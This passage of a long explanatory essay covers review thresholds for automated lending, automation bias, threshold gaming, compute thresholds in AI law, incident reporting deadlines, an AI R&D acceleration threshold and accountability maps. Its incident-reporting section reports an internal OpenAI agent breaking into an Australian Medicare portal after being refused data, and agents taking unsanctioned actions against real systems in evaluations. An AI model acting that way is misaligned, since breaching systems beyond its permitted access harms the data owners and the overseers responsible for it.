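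It would also help if companies did not choose the most important numbers themselves. According to Robohub, the researchers who ran the speed-limit experiment proposed an organisation to set standards for automated enforcement and wanted the code to be open to examination. They also warned against leaving such choices to contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide details that seem minor. A public body could set the floor in the robustness formula after hearing from borrowers as well as lenders. That would be slower, and one floor might suit a small credit union badly. But a consumer group could argue for a stricter number to people with the power to change it before the rule took effect.

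## Setting the threshold at which a decision must go to a person

A public body that set the lender's thresholds would need a way to choose between 5% and 3%. The better figure depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, how often reviewers notice one, and what their time costs, and a short formula combines all three.

### What a review is worth

Let p be the chance that a refusal is wrong, r the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong refusal catches it, and L the loss if the wrong refusal takes effect. (These letters have nothing to do with the earlier inequality about penalties.) A review then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. If each review costs c, the lender should escalate when

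```
p × r × L > c
```

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold itself:

```
p* = c / (r × L)
```

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and a reviewer costs 48 euros an hour, so c is 8 euros. The reviewer catches 80% of wrong refusals, and the lender loses 200 euros in profit whenever it refuses a good customer. The threshold is 8 / (0.8 × 200), or 5%, which is the figure in R1.

But this counts only the lender's losses. If the applicant then has to borrow elsewhere and pays 1,800 euros more, the total loss is 2,000 euros and the threshold falls to 0.5%. The woman whose refusal had a 4% chance of error would get her review, because 8 euros of a reviewer's time would prevent an expected loss of 64 euros. The choice between 5% and 0.5% therefore depends mostly on whose losses are counted. A critic can also work backwards from a declared threshold to the value of L that would justify it.

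The same reasoning supports R1's other threshold, 50,000 euros. If a bad loan above that size typically loses the lender 20,000 euros, the threshold for such loans is 0.05%. Nearly all of them would exceed that, so it is simpler to send them all to a person.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If our reviewer wrongly reverses 2% of correct refusals, and each wrong reversal costs 200 euros, a review is worth 160p − 4(1 − p) euros. That exceeds 8 euros only when p is above about 7.3%, so even a small rate of wrong reversals raises the threshold noticeably.

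The formula also raises the threshold when reviewers catch fewer errors. If tired reviewers catch only 20% of wrong refusals, the threshold (ignoring wrong reversals) rises from 5% to 20%. A lender with poor reviewers could therefore use the formula to justify sending them fewer decisions, when it should first find out why they miss so many wrong refusals.

### Why the system's own estimate is a weak trigger

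R1 uses the system's own estimate of p in the formula. This works only if the estimate is calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the decisions scored at 4% turn out to be wrong, about 10% of those scored at 10%, and so on.

Besides being calibrated, the estimate has to separate risky decisions from safe ones. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, a system that gives every decision a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but no decision reaches the 5% threshold.

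An accurate average can also hide a group with a much higher error rate. If 1,000 refusals all score 4% and 40 of them are wrong, the score matches the overall error rate. But the system could be wrong about 27 of 900 applicants with salaries (3%) and 13 of 100 who are self-employed (13%). R1 would send none of these cases to a person, although the error rate for self-employed applicants is well above the threshold. A lender would find this only if it thought to check calibration separately for that group.

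The same gap in the data often causes both the wrong decision and the confident score. If the system misclassifies a plumber's irregular income as unemployment, it will refuse him with high confidence. A separate model that estimates errors can help if it uses other information, but it may have the same gaps.

For these reasons it is safer to combine the score with triggers that don't depend on the system's assessment of itself. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that companies specify in advance when an AI agent must hand control back. Their conditions include deadlines, limits on the number of attempts, and uncertainty thresholds. In one example, a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge must stop if data missing from a patient's chart stay unresolved for two hours, and it may never sign a discharge order, however high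 its confidence. It must also refer unresolved conflicts, such as two medication lists that disagree, to a clinician "after N attempts". The specification doesn't give a value for N, so someone at the hospital still has to choose one.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 automated decisions a day, and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. Its detector flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones.

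- Wrong decisions flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Correct decisions flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- Total flagged: 585

Only 90 of the 585 flagged decisions, about 15%, are wrong. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 97.5 hours a day. If each reviewer can concentrate for six and a half hours a day, the lender needs 15 of them.

At 8 euros each, the reviews cost 4,680 euros a day. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong decisions they see, they prevent 72 errors a day at 65 euros each, which is worthwhile if an error costs 200 euros. That 65 euros is an average, so the least suspicious cases may still not be worth reviewing. Another 28 errors still take effect each day, because the detector misses 10 and the reviewers miss 18.

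Suppose the lender employs only five reviewers, who together have 32.5 hours a day. They could review a random third of the flagged cases, spend a third as long on each case, or use a stricter detector setting that flags, say, 60% of wrong decisions and 1% of correct ones.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reviewers, all flagged cases | 585 | 90 | 10 minutes |
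| 5 reviewers, a random third | 195 | 30 | 10 minutes |
| 5 reviewers, all flagged cases | 585 | 90 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 5 reviewers, stricter setting | 159 | 60 | 10 minutes |

Reviewing a random third leaves 390 cases unreviewed every day. Under R1, a doubtful refusal cannot take effect until a person decides, so after 20 working days 7,800 applicants would be waiting. Reviewing every case in three minutes is better than reviewing a random third in ten minutes each only if a reviewer catches more than a third as many errors per case in the shorter time. The stricter setting looks best on these figures, but it lets 40 wrong decisions a day take effect without review, instead of 10.

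The lender will most likely rush reviews or choose the stricter detector setting, since both clear the queue. A program could not detect either as a breach of R1, because the formula sets no minimum review time and a new detector setting changes the estimates without changing the 5%.

When the number of reviewers is fixed, the true cost of a review is the benefit of the review it displaces, rather than 8 euros. A threshold that was right for 15 reviewers is therefore wrong for five. If a rule sets the threshold but not the number of reviewers, the lender's budget determines that number, which is the rule's most important term.

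### How well people review

Everything above depends on r, and companies seldom measure it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Green found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and by shifting blame from the agencies that bought them to the frontline employees who review their output.

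Most of this evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. R1 creates a risk of both. A reviewer may approve a wrong refusal because the system proposed it, and nobody checks the refusals that score below 5% for errors.

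Wrong advice can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The paper also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made people less accurate whether or not they thought it came from an AI, so part of the problem may be deference to advice in general.

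The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If staff at the lender could approve a refusal with one click but had to write a justification to reverse it, r would be lower even if they were conscientious.

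Professional reviewers with real responsibility may do better than the worst figures suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias in experts found much weaker effects. The mammogram readers were experts too, but no patient depended on their answers.

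People can also ignore a system they should listen to. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky followed a new risk tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back to their old habits. False alarms are a common reason people ignore a system. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reported that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of hospital software's warnings about prescriptions. Researchers call this alert fatigue. The doctors were often right because the warnings did not matter for that patient, but the habit makes them likely to dismiss the few that do.

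The lender's reviewers face the same temptation, because 495 of the 585 flagged decisions are correct and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 85% of the time. A manager who measured her accuracy would see nothing alarming. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reproduced in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes the evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

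One way to raise r is to ask reviewers to decide before they see the system's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable. They help when they make checking the output easier than doing the task unaided, but otherwise they can make people trust the system more. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who, like a lender's reviewers, judged answers from an AI they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that it is hard to give such judges useful help.

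Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole file, so c rises along with r. A lender can find out whether the extra time is worthwhile by secretly adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. This test is inexpensive and would replace the most doubtful number in the formula, r, with a measured one. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but that awareness doesn't show how many errors they catch.

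Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public could review and reject that justification. This would make R1 harder to adopt, since the lender would have to show what r is before relying on its reviewers. The lender would still need a threshold to decide which cases the reviewers see.

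### How people behave around a cut-off

The errors described so far are honest ones, but people who know where a threshold lies also adjust their behaviour to it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". The effect is especially easy to see with a threshold, because people need to move a case only slightly to change how the rule treats it.

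American banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. Some customers with money to hide avoid the report by making several deposits of 9,500 dollars, so Congress made it a crime to split up transactions for that purpose. The exact rule thus needed a second rule that depends on a person's intent, which a program can't determine from a deposit slip.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described similar behaviour in the English health service, where managers could lose their jobs over missed targets. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Services also disagreed about when the clock started. The share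 of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, too wide a spread for differences between patients to explain.

Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, because the four hours began only when the patient came in. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Reported waiting times had improved dramatically, and Bevan and Hood did not conclude that targets were useless. Some of the improvement was probably genuine, but nobody could tell how much because the people who produced the figures also benefited from good ones.

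A sales manager at a lender could avoid review by offering two loans of 30,000 euros instead of one of 60,000. An engineer under pressure to shorten the queue could adjust the error model until fewer refusals scored above 5%, perhaps sincerely believing that the old model was too cautious. Both changes would produce an unusual number of cases just below the threshold, so an auditor should plot the distribution of scores and loan amounts as well as check that each case above the threshold went to a person.

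Random review is a useful defence too. In the example, the detector does not flag 9,415 decisions a day, and 10 of them are wrong. If reviewers also checked 100 of these at random each day, and caught 80% of the errors they saw, they would normally find one about every 12 days. If they started to find one every other day, the detector would have deteriorated or somebody would have moved cases below the threshold. Secret or shifting thresholds would also make gaming harder, but they would reduce the openness that lets applicants object to a threshold.

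### Training compute as a threshold

Laws on advanced AI models use a threshold for a related purpose. Regulators can't examine every model closely, so the laws single out those that took a great deal of computation to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, such as additions and multiplications. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

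California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to the Californian law.

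A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

```
6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations
```

That is just below the European line. With 120 billion parameters it would need 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed the line.

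Compute has advantages as a proxy for danger. Models trained with more of it are generally more capable, so a law can impose duties before anyone has shown what a model can do. Developers already track compute because it is expensive, and a computing provider's records can help check their figures. Small companies and universities rarely come near the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes this case but recommends compute only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer examination.

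The main objection is that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using 1.25 × 10^24 three years later. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model compute for longer when it answers a question, and neither adds much to the small model's own training compute. A specialised model for designing proteins might also be dangerous in a way that its size doesn't indicate.

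Outsiders often have to estimate the figure, too. Schwab and colleagues relied on published estimates to conclude that Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, had trained no model above California's threshold by the end of July 2026. An outsider's estimate could easily be far enough off to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

A regulator who set thresholds by what a model can do, instead of by compute, would be measuring the right thing, but less precisely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

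The EU's compromise seems sensible. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold or change the threshold as technology changes. The threshold then only determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make its case first. This is less predictable than a threshold without exceptions, but it limits the damage when the threshold is wrong.

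### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Other rules require a developer to tell an authority within a fixed time when something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

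A recent case shows how much can happen outside such deadlines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the safeguards the company puts on its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

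| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

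If a 15-day deadline had begun on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. But neither would have covered the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, which it found only after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A deadline that starts at discovery can even reward a company for not looking for breaches. To prevent this, a rule also has to require monitoring and start the deadline when a competent company would have noticed the breach, although that second condition is a standard rather than a formal rule.

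Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed disclosing the incident because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. The delay is understandable, since a hasty report may be wrong, but the portal remained vulnerable in the meantime. A rule can address both concerns by requiring a brief warning at once and a full report later. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

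The agency was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the email. It took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. A deadline for sending a report achieves little if nobody is required to read it.

The Californian deadline also probably would not have applied to a breach like this one. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, and this agent seems to have caused none of these. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. These gaps matter particularly for AI agents. Schwab and colleagues also report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases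 of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs. Each case might fall below a threshold of harm, but a regulator would learn a good deal from seeing them together.

Australia eventually held OpenAI to account without a dedicated law. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October to answer for the breach. They could question him only because OpenAI had reported its own agent, so a reporting rule should not punish incidents so heavily that companies prefer to keep quiet about them.

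### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for something much harder to observe than a definite event like the Medicare breach, the degree to which AI is speeding up the development of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the July 2026 version as requiring two conditions. The company must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing that research, rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

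Whether the ratio reaches the threshold of 2 depends on the choice of measure and baseline. If a capability index now rises by 20 points a year and rose by 10 before, the ratio is 2. If the earlier rate was 10.5, the ratio is about 1.9 and the threshold is not crossed. The word "expect" also allows a forecast to cross the threshold with no change in the measurements.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of mid-July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which Anthropic showed to METR, gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up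 of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was probably accurate given its best estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to 2.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question with unusual access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is only 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already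 crossed the threshold at the time.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, five days after METR published. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

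The case shows some strengths of a declared threshold. Because Anthropic had committed to a number, METR could compare the evidence with it, and readers could ask why 1.97 didn't count as 2. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold. The word "expect" also helped, because a company that has to wait for proof of acceleration may get it too late to prepare.

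But the company itself decided when its threshold had been crossed, and its interests are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making AI-accelerated research the core of the business plan. Such a plan gives the company a reason to avoid any threshold that might slow the research, and a reason to tell investors that the research is speeding up. We can't tell from the declaration which motive prevailed, if either did.

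Outside checks existed but were limited. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't. METR did review the relevant part, and had earlier criticised Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion on the same risk. METR then expected the company to revise the public text, so outside criticism can have an effect even without any power to punish. However, Anthropic could redact METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since spreading such methods could increase the danger the threshold is meant to guard against, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

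A public authority with access to the full evidence could reduce this problem without publishing the company's methods, but few authorities can do this at present. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have no leading AI developer of their own. They found that almost every evaluation body there lacked the power to act on its findings.

Whoever decides also needs a rule for doubtful cases. A range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values on both sides of 2, so it doesn't settle whether the company has crossed the threshold. The lender's formula suggests that when the possible loss is very large compared with the cost of extra scrutiny, a modest probability of loss is enough to justify the scrutiny. A regulator could therefore treat the threshold as crossed whenever the plausible range includes 2, unless the developer shows otherwise. This rule would cause some false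 alarms, and it would be hard to defend if crossing the threshold meant stopping all research. If crossing it meant only an external review, it would make little sense to wait until the central estimate reached 2.

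## Naming an accountable person for every output

R1 determines which decisions a person sees. In the example of 10,000 decisions a day, the lender's detector leaves 9,415 unflagged, and R2 requires an accountable person for those too.

### A complete map is easy to draw

Let O be the set of the lender's outputs and P the set of people it could name. R2 then requires a total function from O to P:

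```
f : O → P
```

A total function assigns exactly one person to every output. This is stricter than the earlier temporal logic formula, which let the lender name ten people at once. With only one person named, two managers can't each claim the other was in charge.

A program can check R2 by looking up every output in the map. But the lender can pass the check by naming one person for everything:

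```
f(o) = head of consumer lending, for every o in O
```

She would need more than eight hours a day to give each of the 10,000 decisions three seconds. Requiring more than one name would achieve little, because the lender could alternate between two. A daily cap on outputs per person would be harder to evade. If each output deserved five minutes, and people could concentrate for six and a half hours a day, the cap would be 78 outputs, so the lender would need 129 accountable people and would save very little by automating.

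Making one person accountable for every output can sometimes be reasonable, though. A newspaper's editor can answer for articles she hasn't read because she can read any of them before publication, hire more staff or hold the front page. The head of consumer lending likewise needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to explain what happened and the resources to do the job, and she must have accepted the role.

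| What she needs | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Her account has permission to pause the system and reverse decisions | Whether her employer would punish her for using it |
| Knowledge | She completed the training and opened the latest error report | Whether she understood them |
| Resources | Her budget and number of staff | Whether they are enough |
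| Acceptance | She signed a dated description of the role | Whether she was free to refuse |

The lender could add the checks in the middle column to R2 and keep the rule formal. They would catch the worst maps, such as one that names a manager who left in March. A drill would give better evidence of the named person's power. The lender could ask her without warning to pause the system, and record how long she took.

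AI agents make the responsibility map harder to maintain. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, estimate that machine identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses to act, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Agents also create and instruct other agents, and companies rarely assign anyone to answer for this delegation. A rule that each new agent inherits the accountable person of the agent that created it would again give every output an accountable person, but people would then answer for agents they had never heard of.

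### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands, which Bovens raised about organisations, goes back to a 1980 paper on public officials by the political scientist Dennis Thompson. Even if outsiders can identify everyone involved, each person may have done or known too little to be blamed for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

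The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. A programmer had made a timing error. The designers had also removed hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models, and operators saw cryptic error messages so often that they had learned to continue past them. When hospitals reported the first injuries, the manufacturer insisted that its machine could not have caused them.

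If a responsibility map had named the manufacturer's chief engineer, the hospitals would have known whom to question after the first overdose. That might have prevented some of the later ones. But being named would not have meant that the engineer was at fault. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* warns that a search for one culprit can obscure serious problems and make that person a scapegoat. It is therefore safer to give the named person a duty to respond, and to decide who was at fault only after an investigation.

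### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, too many of them might be responsible for it, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that with learning machines there may be nobody responsible.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can, at least in principle, predict and control it.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine can't predict its future behaviour, even in principle.
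3. So neither is responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

Daniel Tigard denied this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and that we can still use enough of them when machines are unpredictable. Premise 1 also seems too strong. A lender can't predict which refusals will be wrong, but it knows that some will be and can estimate how many. If a man lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground and it bites a child, we hold him responsible even though he couldn't have predicted which child.

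Matthias could reply that the man is responsible for releasing the dog, not for the bite. This distinction affects whose name belongs in the responsibility map, though it makes little difference to the child, or to an applicant whom the lender has to compensate either way. On this view, the responsible people are those who chose to release the system knowing its error rate, not the clerk who happened to be on duty when it made a mistake.

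### Moral crumple zones

In practice, the blame often falls on the human operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and compared the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

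*Moral crumple zones*, a column in the Observer, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

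The driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, so she was partly to blame. People in a moral crumple zone may deserve some blame, but they bear far more than their control over the system justifies.

R2 could put the lender's reviewers in this position. If the map names whichever reviewer approved a refusal, she will answer for errors she had three minutes to find, while the map leaves out the managers who set her workload. The lender can check for this by comparing the names in the map with the list of people who can change the model, the thresholds or the number of reviewers. If nobody is on both lists, the map assigns blame only to people who can't fix the system.

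### Actual causation

It would be fairer to work out what each person contributed. Under the usual legal test, the but-for test, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose that the lender buys scores from two credit bureaus, that the system refuses anyone with a low score from either, and that both give an applicant a low score. If only one bureau had given her a good score, the system would still have refused her, so by the but-for test neither score caused the refusal.

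In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation that avoids this result. Here is a simplified version of its test for whether A caused B.

1. Write a model that lists the relevant variables and shows how each depends on the others. Here, the system refuses if either score is low.
2. Confirm that A and B both happened.
3. Look for a change to the other variables that would make B depend on A. If the second score had been good, the refusal would depend on the first.
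4. Check that B still happens if A does, with that change in place, even if we hold any of the steps between A and B at what actually happened.
5. Remove anything from A that the result doesn't need.

Each low score passes, so each is a cause.

Step 4 handles cases in which one event causes the outcome before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw passes step 3. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. His throw therefore fails step 4 and isn't a cause.

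### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this yes-or-no test into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on A. If A is a cause, then

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

If A isn't a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree falls to 1/501. Each of the two low credit scores has a degree of 1/2.

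The degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. They total 6 for the six voters on the winning side of the 6–5 vote, and about 1.8 for the eleven voters in the 11–0 vote. A court therefore couldn't use the degrees directly as each person's share of a fine.

Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which takes into account what a person knew. It is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

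### Why causal contribution doesn't settle blame

Someone has to choose the model, and that choice affects each person's degree of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper by Halpern, describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. If the model allows the first voter to split the eight votes 4–4, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it doesn't, the three votes could never have changed the outcome and the degree is 0. Similarly, the head of consumer lending has no responsibility for a refusal in a model that contains only the two scores. If we add a variable for her approval of the system, and no refusal could have happened without it, her degree is 1.

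The numbers also don't measure whether anyone acted wrongly. If the first bureau gave a low score because the applicant had defaulted on a loan, and the second because it had confused her with someone else, each still has a degree of 1/2. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner note in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) that the earlier measures don't account for how good or bad the outcomes were, what else people could have done, or what they intended.

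Failures to act cause even more trouble for causal analysis. A reviewer could have stopped the refusal by opening the file, and a receptionist could have stopped it by unplugging the server, so a causal model can treat both omissions as causes. We blame only the reviewer because checking files was her job, which we know from her contract rather than from the model. Causal analysis can help the lender find what to repair, but it can't replace R2, because somebody has to assign duties before we can tell which omissions matter.

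### Tracing failures in AI agents

The lender could write equations for two credit scores, but nobody has such equations for a group of AI agents that plan, search and write code together. Researchers instead give a language model the log of a failed task and ask it which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 such failures. The best methods at the time found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

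Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on part of the same benchmark. On short logs, averaging nine steps, the models found the right agent in 57% to 67% of cases and the right step in 43% to 52%. On longer logs, averaging 29 steps, they found the agent in 57% to 82% and the step in 25% to 39%. The percentages imply only 28 longer logs, so a single log changes those scores by nearly four points.

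A company can trace failures much more accurately if its logs include everything each agent received as well as what it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these full logs with logs of outputs alone. With full logs, the tracing method identified the correct step in 30% of cases, up from 17%, and the correct agent in 66%, up from 54%. Letting the method rerun the system to test possible causes raised its accuracy on steps to 33%.

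Real failures can also be much longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 of them, with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the original mistake. The paper's method found the right step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible role in 51.1%. The score for roles is only 10.8 points more than the 40.3% you would get by always guessing the most common role for each type of task.

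| Test | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, long logs, best of five models (Zheng and colleagues) | 82% | 39% |
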